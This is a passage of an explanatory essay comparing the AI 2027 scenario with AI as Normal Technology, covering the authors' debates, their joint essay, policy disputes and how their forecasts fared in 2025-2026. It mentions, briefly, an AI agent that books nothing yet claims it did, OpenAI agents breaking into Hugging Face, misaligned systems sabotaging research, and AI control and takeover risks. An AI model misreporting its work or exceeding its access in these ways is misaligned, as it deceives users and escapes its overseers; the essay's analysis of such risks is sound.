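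Clark uses "normal" to mean that life would go on much as it does now, while the Princeton authors mean that AI would follow the path of electricity, which changed nearly everything over several decades. They could accept many of his predictions and still disagree about the dates. The label had reached more people than the argument behind it. Three weeks after the lecture, Ohm wrote that the phrase would lead to "constructive misinterpretation", and to some extent it already had.

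Clark also said in the lecture that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could do it in an orderly way, but that companies and countries would keep racing without global coordination. That September his colleague Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

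This argument was about a different question from the one that divided AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed about how dangerous it was to go fast and whether their rivals would slow down too. All four run companies that are spending enormous sums to make AI more powerful, and none of them had concluded that it would change the world too slowly to worry about. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans, much as the doomers had warned in 2023.

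A person's view of how quickly AI would spread was also not enough to predict which side they would take. If the risks of AI come mainly from its use in the wider world, there is less reason to slow down the labs. But someone who expects hospitals and law firms to take decades to change might still want a lab to pause after its own agents had broken into another company.

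## What have the two sides agreed on, and where do their policies part?

Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors expect much the same world until about 2029, and they support many of the same laws. They disagree about what governments should do before anyone knows whose long-term forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prepare society to withstand harm from AI, without restricting who may build it. The AI 2027 team wants governments to act before any company has a superintelligence, because they may be unable to afterwards.

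### From debates to a joint essay

In April 2025, when both forecasts appeared, the magazine Asterisk published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation in which Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra looked for evidence that would separate their views. Cotra, a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, isn't an AI 2027 author, but she shares the team's fear that companies will use AI mainly to speed up AI research. Cotra thought she and Narayanan were partly answering different questions. He was thinking about when AI would have spread everywhere, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms. She was thinking about where the first disaster might happen, which a criminal could cause without waiting for a regulator's approval.

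Narayanan named several results that would change his mind, including a personal assistant that could send emails and book flights without special preparation by 2025 or 2026, and a shopping agent that worked reliably. The shopping agent would count even if it was far too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

On 6 May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation hosted a debate between Lifland and Kapoor. The blogger dkalish reports in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that both wanted more openness about what AI models can do and a government better prepared for shocks such as sudden job losses. But Kapoor expected checking AI's work to become a lasting part of many people's jobs, while Lifland expected AI to take over that task after a brief transition.

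Narayanan then debated Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast, in an episode also released on 4 June as Bankless' *AI Debate* (2025). When Narayanan predicted that 2027 would look more or less like 2025, Kokotajlo agreed. In AI 2027, that year's changes happen inside the AI companies, and the new factories go up in 2028. Kokotajlo also said he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence arrived in 2037, because researchers would have had time to improve alignment and control. Narayanan said the world would be in a bad place if AI's capabilities sped up enormously and research on control didn't.

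Kapoor debated Kokotajlo as well, and the two have appeared together at a live recording of the podcast Hard Fork.

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini drew on conversations there and elsewhere to draft a joint essay, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. On 12 November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it on Asterisk's blog as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen represented AI 2027 in the essay. Scott Alexander, who had written the team's sharpest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, did not take part.

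### Before and after strong AGI

In the first of the joint essay's eleven points, the two teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, which they describe as something like "humans in the cloud". Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to move to other tasks, and industries will hand work to AI slowly, as they become convinced that it is reliable. When AI automates part of AI research, some other part will hold the process back, so research will accelerate, "but not dramatically so".

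This is a large concession from the AI 2027 team, because their superhuman coder makes research five times as fast while people still choose the experiments, and so falls well short of strong AGI. They qualify this in a footnote, saying they expect AI to stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if AI matches the best people in many jobs long before it does in nearly all of them. Nobody defined "dramatically", so METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled doesn't clearly contradict the point.

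In return, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. Earlier technologies left people with other work to do. For example, a bookkeeper whose software takes over the invoices can spend more time advising clients. Strong AGI could advise the clients too, and it would learn any other job at least as quickly as the bookkeeper and do it more cheaply.

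Much of this agreement follows from the definition of strong AGI. If it can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and at lower cost, its effects can hardly resemble those of electricity. People can accept that whether they expect strong AGI in 2030 or never.

The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can build AGI soon. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so they don't think a company can produce it in a lab. They say that if it did arrive within ten years, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. If it came gradually, their framework might still help, although they don't claim to see that far ahead. The AI 2027 team thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade. In November 2025 their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, two to four years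 later than their medians when they published the scenario.

Both sides also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor go further than their reputation suggests, saying that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, just as machines now do far more physical work than people. The AI 2027 side makes a much larger claim, that AI will quickly go on to become more important than any technology ever invented.

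### Forecasts up to 2029

Both teams think that by 2027 or 2028, a single AI system with no special tuning for each test could match or beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, three leading models of 2025. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

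They compare the AI with a human travel agent. The person may choose a flight that leaves too early in the morning, but won't book a customer to London by mistake. An AI might fail to navigate a website's menus, book nothing and then claim that it had. A system can do well on average and still make worse mistakes than any person would, because rare problems come in many kinds and each has to be handled.

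The two sides disagree about how well benchmark scores reflect AI's usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the benchmarks measure real work, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI 2027 accepts a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and it treats some tests, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. It also expects developers to fix failures like the botched booking, plausibly within five years and probably within ten.

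The teams predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, that most people would still have jobs early that year, and that AI would not yet be discovering new science on its own. The AI 2027 authors agree with this "only barely", since Kokotajlo's median is just a year later. These predictions are riskier than forecasts that something is possible, which can hardly turn out wrong.

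### What they agree on about safety

Both teams consider alignment unsolved and want more research on it, such as reading the reasoning models write out before they answer, studying how models work internally, and finding ways to supervise AI that knows more than its supervisor. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. They therefore want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and avoid giving any system enough power to cause a catastrophe.

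That advice fits Narayanan and Kapoor's views. AI 2027 accepts it for today's weaker systems but expects control to fail as AI becomes more capable than people, so it treats alignment as far more urgent.

The teams also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. The AI 2027 team, though it fears AI more, suggests in a footnote that people might one day sensibly hand over important decisions, once someone has rigorously shown that an AI is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan is less willing to consider this. He told Kokotajlo that if AI systems own wealth and run factories with legal authority, "we've already lost", even if no catastrophe follows, because he considers such a world incompatible with democracy.

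### What governments should do now

The joint essay's last four points are about policy. The teams want governments to make AI companies disclose their safety measures and to strengthen whistleblower protections. They think independent auditors should test systems during training as well as at the end. Outside researchers should have "safe harbors", meaning protection from legal or other penalties when they study a company's models in good faith. Governments should hire enough technical experts to evaluate AI for themselves and to coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place alone.

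Both sides think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. Wider use brings immediate benefits, helps people learn what AI does badly, and lets defenders practise using it against cyberattacks. But they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

Finally, they agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and that governments should look out for one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, but they still want the public to know about companies' latest capabilities, their safety incidents and the rules they try to build into their models. Narayanan had explained why when Cotra asked him to imagine that full access to an AI company's records showed its staff letting AI lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views, and that he strongly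 supported measures to make such information available. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 gave outsiders some of this access, although the company removed much of the evidence before publication.

The teams' agreement doesn't cover what a government should do if it finds an intelligence explosion under way. The government could publish the facts, send inspectors or order the company to stop, but the teams don't say which.

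### Agreement, or a postponed argument?

The two teams disagree about the long-term future but make nearly the same predictions for the next few years, so events in those years can do little to show who is right. Suppose someone considers the two forecasts equally likely to be right, and both imply a 90 percent chance that most office jobs will look familiar in 2028. If most do, that person should still consider the forecasts equally likely to be right.

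The teams recognised this problem and said they were working together on measurements that would show earlier which future was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued for "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an AI agent one long, realistic task and study closely how the agent carries it out. In May 2026, they and three coauthors criticised Google's published account of one such test, in which a team of agents had reportedly built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The account disclosed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. Both sides will need those details to accept a result as evidence.

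The agreement on policy is more substantial because it doesn't depend on the forecasts. A law that protects whistleblowers is useful whether superintelligence is two years away or impossible. This agreement largely predates the joint essay. Months earlier, in the AI Futures Project post, Alexander had called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents" and written that they shared many of his team's recommendations, including transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

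In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had not yet seen concrete action from the US federal government even on policies both sides supported, such as transparency, auditing and safe harbors.

### Resilience or restriction

The remaining 25 percent is largely about nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject it and put resilience first, by acting now to help society cope with whatever happens. They acknowledge that a defence against one kind of future can make the other worse. Keeping AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it would concentrate the market and create single points of failure. Encouraging open models, which anyone can download and run, spreads power and expertise but could release a superintelligence that nobody can contain.

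Kapoor and Narayanan developed the case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It replies to Derek Thompson, who had accepted their argument about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary regulation. They say their case on safety never relied on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on what society does to help the defenders.

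Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it does any of the following:

- It restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law, for example through an emergency order.

The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. They consider voluntary tests before a model's release and export controls on chips to be modest measures. A licence for every new model would be much more extreme.

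AI as Normal Technology objects to nonproliferation mainly on the practical ground that dangerous abilities would keep spreading anyway. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they work only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material. The basic techniques are public, and open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To contain a dangerous ability, a government would therefore have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps even where researchers may travel. A single cheaper way to train models could still make all these restrictions ineffective, leaving society unprepared for the danger.

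Resilience policies target later steps toward harm. Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI. For computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a defensive tool because defenders could use them too and had better access to their own systems.

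Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful. Early in the internet's history, 15-year-olds brought down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now, and protecting them would take money and cooperation from many agencies. They concede that the US government isn't known for that kind of cooperation, and they think this difficulty helps explain why restricting a few companies looks attractive.

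Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should focus on preparing for a dangerous capability, because restrictions can delay its spread by only a few months. In AI 2027, however, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, so even a short delay could decide the outcome. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of resilience also concern people who misuse AI. Screening DNA orders, for instance, would not stop a misaligned system from sabotaging research inside the company that built it. Alexander adds that defensive AI can't offset the threat if the defenders' systems are also misaligned.

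### Would a pause ever be justified?

Cotra asked Narayanan to suppose that a randomised trial in 2025 had shown that AI could guide ordinary high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he would hope for earlier warnings from regular testing, and he would rather control the materials than pause AI development. Cotra then asked what to do if the warning came late and securing the materials took time. Narayanan said he could see some version of a pause being justified if the evidence was strong enough and a pause would keep the ability from attackers, which would require open models to be well behind the best closed ones.

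Cotra pointed out that by the time such a trial produced its result, people might wish they had restricted open models two years earlier. Narayanan agreed that having this option had some value, but thought its drawbacks were too great to accept without much more evidence. He also thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took heavy-handed action against speculative risks. As an example of the likely reaction, he cited the strong opposition to SB 1047, a California safety bill he considered relatively weak. The state's governor vetoed it in 2024.

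Narayanan's conditions are hard to meet in time. A pause would work only if open models lagged far behind, and he opposes the early restrictions that would keep them behind. He partly relies on progress being gradual enough to provide warnings, and argues that policymakers otherwise have no evidence to act on. He compares demanding burdensome precautions against a danger that gives no measurable sign to demanding preparations for aliens who might land tomorrow. In response, Cotra proposed looking for signs inside AI companies, which is one reason both of them cared so much about transparency.

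### The dispute over speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero, and that further research could show whether it is. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, the number reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones soon settled the question. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects events that nobody can know in advance.

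Alexander doesn't think the distinction holds. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent, and another quarter put it above 40 percent. Research could also change those estimates, for example by uncovering a government's secret plans. And Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously other harms that nobody has a precise model of, including the possibility that AI will erode social trust.

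Alexander's larger objection is that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as though it doesn't exist. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups who disagreed about the new coronavirus. One extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic, while the other pointed out that the world rarely changes so fast and thought the worst cases unlikely, though it couldn't say exactly why. Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor reason like the second group.

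One pandemic can't show how often such alarms are right, and Alexander also mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. He concedes that the risk from AI is harder to estimate than the risk of nuclear war. But his argument shows that "speculative" covers a range of cases with no sharp boundary, so the label alone can't justify ignoring a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite ask anyone to ignore these risks. The reviewer for Jotwell thinks they oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill, and not laws against the present harms of AI.

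Alexander makes a similar argument about distant risks. He guesses from Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the early Industrial Revolution that they expect whatever follows the world they describe to be 50 to 100 years away. Even then, he says, today's children would have to face the problem. He lists other problems that people wish earlier generations had dealt with, including government debt, expensive housing and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. But earlier generations could have seen how borrowing leads to debt, whereas Narayanan told Cotra that nobody yet knows enough to reason usefully about a world in which AI runs entire companies, so preparations for it could easily address the wrong problems.

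### Which policies are bets?

The table sorts the main proposals by how they would turn out in each future, according to the two sides' arguments.

| | Helps if superintelligence comes soon | Does harm if superintelligence comes soon |
|---|---|---|
| Helps if AI stays normal | Transparency, audits, whistleblower protection, government expertise, DNA screening, better computer security | Encouraging open models |
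| Does harm if AI stays normal | Licences to build powerful AI, limits on open models | Secret automation of AI research, AI in control of critical systems, government support for an AI race |

Governments can adopt everything in the top left without deciding who is right, and they have reason to avoid everything in the bottom right. The other two boxes contain the bets. Suppose a restriction costs C if AI stays normal and prevents damage of B if superintelligence comes soon, and the chance of superintelligence is p. On average, the restriction is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

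p > C/(B + C)

If the damage is 99 times the cost, the restriction is worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1 percent should oppose the restriction, and someone who puts it at 10 percent should support it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of deciding. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes, and estimates of their probability often differ by factors of ten or more. They also doubt that anyone can quantify the value of the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Alexander replies that people still have to use the best judgement available, since a government that refuses to estimate the probability still relies on an implicit estimate when it leaves AI unrestricted.

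Alexander would also move some restrictions to the top left. He says his team doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and he expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open models do. He says most real proposals would regulate large companies or have countries such as the United States and China agree on limits. These measures could reduce the companies' power as well as the danger from misaligned AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that open models soon catch up, so rules for large companies either stop working or spread to everyone else. Both sides could be right if limits on the largest companies are useful for several months and then become either pointless or much more intrusive.

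### When to slow down

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already argued in their debate about when to intervene. Kokotajlo agreed that a government could in principle refuse to put superintelligent AI in charge of factories. But he expected AI companies to warn that China was doing it, and thought the companies' opponents would lose the political fight. He wanted to intervene earlier, before the companies had such systems. He said he would probably retire and spend time with his family if events reached the point that AI 2027 describes for March 2028.

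Narayanan wants to intervene by withholding power, starting with subsidies and special economic zones for AI companies. He considers refusing these much easier to defend than forcing anyone to pause. He also trusts hospitals, banks and law firms to insist on oversight, partly because courts will hold them responsible for mistakes. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. Narayanan too has a point at which he would give up: he said he would retire if national policy came to revolve around a race to AGI, even before anyone had superintelligence.

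He also worried that AI 2027 could help start such a race by convincing each country that the other had already joined it. Kokotajlo called this his "number one concern" about the scenario and the thing he would be most likely to regret on his deathbed. He published it anyway because he thought the companies were aiming for that future and would soon make the same argument about China themselves.

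These positions bear on Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slower pace. A slowdown before any company has superintelligence would come when Kokotajlo wanted people to act. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's three tests, a voluntary slowdown raises no problem of government power, but a compulsory one would need a strong justification, especially if it came by executive order. Two of those tests became easier to meet in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the harm had already happened and a government would be restricting the company whose agents had caused it.

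## Which forecast do the events of 2025 and 2026 favour?

AI development has followed the early part of *AI 2027* fairly closely, at roughly three quarters of the predicted speed. This is limited evidence against *AI as Normal Technology*, because that paper never predicted that models would stop improving, and both forecasts expected most people's lives to change little by 2026. Most of the events that would show which forecast is better are still to come.

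### How AI 2027's authors grade it

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and calculated the pace of progress on each as a percentage of the predicted pace. If AI 2027 predicted that a rise would take eight months and it took twelve, the pace would be 67 percent. They put the overall pace at about 65 percent and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

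| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | The central curve of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
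| AI's speed-up of AI research | A clear rise during 2025 | About the level the team had assumed for the start of 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, but probably no training run much larger than that of February 2025 |

A simple average over all 15 predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power. The team averaged by category instead, to stop computing power from dominating the result, and got between 58 and 66 percent.

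The slow progress on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect flaws in the test. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those had checks that rejected correct solutions. If models can't pass any of these flawed problems without having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen them could score at most about 84 percent, just below what AI 2027 predicted.

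The result for time horizons depends on which curve one uses. The pace was only 0.66 when measured against the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error.

AI 2027 places its takeoff in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after it went online. At 65 percent of the forecast speed, the same events would fall between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

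Some of the predictions without numbers were easy. AI 2027 said that companies would train models to follow a written description of how they should behave, which was already true when it appeared. A better prediction was that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations and bungle tasks in practice, but still find a place in many companies. AI 2027 was wrong about the race between American companies. It gave the leader an advantage of three to nine months, while the AI Futures Project team thinks the real lead was two months at most. In the comments on its post, the team also agreed with a reader that the public was getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff, a much shorter delay than AI 2027 suggests.

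By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised the grade to between 70 and 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used 75 percent in his own forecasts. Part of the increase may have come about because the team dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which had done badly, and those about computing power in late 2025. Dropping them is reasonable if the aim is to measure how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the two grades hard to compare.

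AI 2027's chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate than the one before it. In the story, China merges its AI projects and prioritises acquiring chips, but the team saw no sign of this. They also concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security the story gives its leading company, because neither could yet protect itself against its own AI agents. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how much the public would care about AI. The survey the team had chosen showed no increase, though the team thinks AI had become more prominent and the survey was a poor measure.

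### Does the average hide the number that matters?

Steve Newman objected that the 65 percent came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. He thought the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, since the whole takeoff depends on it. The team had graded that part at only 17 percent.

Kokotajlo replied on Newman's site, Second Thoughts, that this figure is easy to misread. When the team wrote AI 2027, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. The speed-up then grew about as much as they had expected, but from a lower starting point. For example, if they had predicted a rise from 10 to 20 percent in a year and now think it rose from 2 to 11, the speed-up grew by nine points instead of ten. But it finished only one point above the predicted start, so their method would put progress at 10 percent of the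 predicted pace.

Newman accepted the explanation and corrected his post. His criticism still has some merit, because a takeoff depends on how much AI contributes as well as how fast that contribution is growing. Lifland added that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the grade for the most important prediction is the least certain.

Later evidence favours AI 2027 here. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October estimate is close to that, with progress at Anthropic roughly twice as fast as the company's own earlier pace. But the estimate is very uncertain, and AI 2027 uses a different baseline, which is what people could do without any AI.

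Revenue has grown faster than AI 2027 projected, but company valuations are so far below its forecast. The scenario puts the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The scenario also values the leading company at $2.5 trillion or more by the end of the year. In late September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

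Lifland thinks this revenue should count for much more than stories about businesses that struggle to use AI. Newman agrees that the revenue is extraordinary for such a young technology, but he finds it low for models with such high test scores. If an AI could do a day of skilled work for a few dollars, he would expect companies to spend far more on it. His argument fits Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about benchmarks, but spending could also be low because even an excellent product takes time to reach all its customers.

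One of Newman's readers raised a more basic problem with any grade. AI 2027 tells two stories, one in which things continue much as before until early 2027, and one in which AI suddenly becomes able to do most office work. A good grade for the first is only weak evidence for the second. It shows that the forecasters understood how AI companies would use their models, but someone could have predicted 2025 and 2026 perfectly by extending trends and still be wrong about a takeoff.

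### How the authors' dates have moved

The table shows the date by which each author gave a milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The team defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the joint essay's "strong AGI". Full coding automation means that a company would rather lose all its programmers than lose its AI.

| Forecast made in | Strong AGI: Kokotajlo | Strong AGI: Lifland | Strong AGI: Larsen | Coding: Kokotajlo | Coding: Lifland |
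|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 | | 2030 (superhuman coder, a higher bar) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

In 2025 the team moved its forecast dates later, mainly because it lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Lifland cited this result and the corrections to the timelines model when he moved his date for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July. He moved it to 2035 in November after seeing early results from the team's new model.

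According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing the authors' old modal year with a newer median. Over a longer period, Lifland's median has instead moved earlier, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022 and 2038 at the start of 2024.

Then coding agents improved sharply. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls finishing a video about why experts were moving their AGI forecasts later just as the evidence began to favour earlier dates. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, which people could leave to work on a substantial project without expecting it to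 fail in the first few minutes.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives similar reasons for the earlier dates. The newest models had kept to the fast trend in METR's tests, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one. At a steady doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, over a third of the total shift.

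The remaining disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland is also partly one of intuition. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that when Kokotajlo imagines coding agents continuing to improve, full automation in 2027 or 2028 feels right to him, while Lifland's own intuition is that it will take longer.

In August 2026, the team's estimates from time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed-up gave similar dates for full coding automation, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for each method, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They admit that they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple version of one method before he chose his numbers for it. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was too certain and lowered its 70 percent chance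 of full coding automation by January 2030 to 60 percent. By November, the team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Since August, the team has forecast only what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If a government or company slows AI down and it arrives later than forecast, the delay won't count against the team. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to prove wrong, since in almost any future someone will have slowed AI development in some way.

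### METR's scale runs out

Time horizons have influenced these dates more than any other measurement has. The first two values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a March correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
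| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long. If a model passes almost every task, its time horizon depends on a handful of the longest ones, and one lucky success can change the result a lot. This leaves one of AI 2027's main predictions for 2026 without a usable test. On its central curve, AI would reach a horizon of about three working weeks at 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, far beyond what METR's current tasks can measure.

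Even the reliable values are easy to over-interpret. Wiblin points out that the tasks are cleanly specified work in software, computer security and machine learning, probably the things AI does best. Programming also becomes a smaller part of what staff at AI companies do as AI takes over more of it. And the people whose times METR recorded had never seen the code before. Someone who worked on it every day might finish much faster, perhaps in a tenth of the time in some cases, so a 12-hour task could take the person a company would normally assign little more than an hour.

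Wiblin's last caution is about reliability. According to a rule of thumb METR uses, when a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A company can let the model retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but retrying won't help with those it never does.

A model's time horizon can depend heavily on the reliability required. For programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a horizon at the end of 2026 of years or even decades at 50 percent reliability, but hours or days at 90 percent. People arguing for and against AI 2027 could therefore cite very different horizons for the same model.

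### How the joint forecasts are doing

In their joint essay on Asterisk's blog, the two teams forecast that AI could soon match experts on benchmarks, even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Of their joint forecasts, this one has moved furthest towards coming true. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5 percent around its release in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

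The fairer figure is probably 62.7 percent, because the forecast was about a single system without special tuning. The model is still well behind people, who can solve every game. On the older ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI reports 98.5 percent for the same model. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, although Epoch AI corrected the problems in between.

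These results came early, but they are weak evidence for one forecast over the other. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that someone who doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor are in this position.

It is too early to judge the joint forecast that AI might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI launched an agent and showed it booking a trip on Expedia, but few people took to using it. In July 2026, Wiblin still found a large gap between AI's performance on tidy tasks and on messy ones. His evidence includes a real café and a real shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

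The forecast that AI would not be discovering new science on its own by early 2029 is at greater risk of being wrong. By July 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which included 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. One contains a claimed proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, among the best-known open problems in mathematics.

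Many of the manuscripts include proofs written in Lean, a program that checks every step. A Lean proof is almost certainly valid if the person or model that wrote it stated the theorem correctly. The others need mathematicians to read them, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could contain errors. The Next Web reported that the Hodge proof had not followed the usual procedure. Even if all 722 are correct, Lean can't show whether the results are important or how much people did to choose the problems.

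Credit for a discovery is even harder to assign outside mathematics. When Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped to find a new enzyme system, *The New York Times* reported that researchers in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. Claude's contribution doesn't meet the standard of independent discovery.

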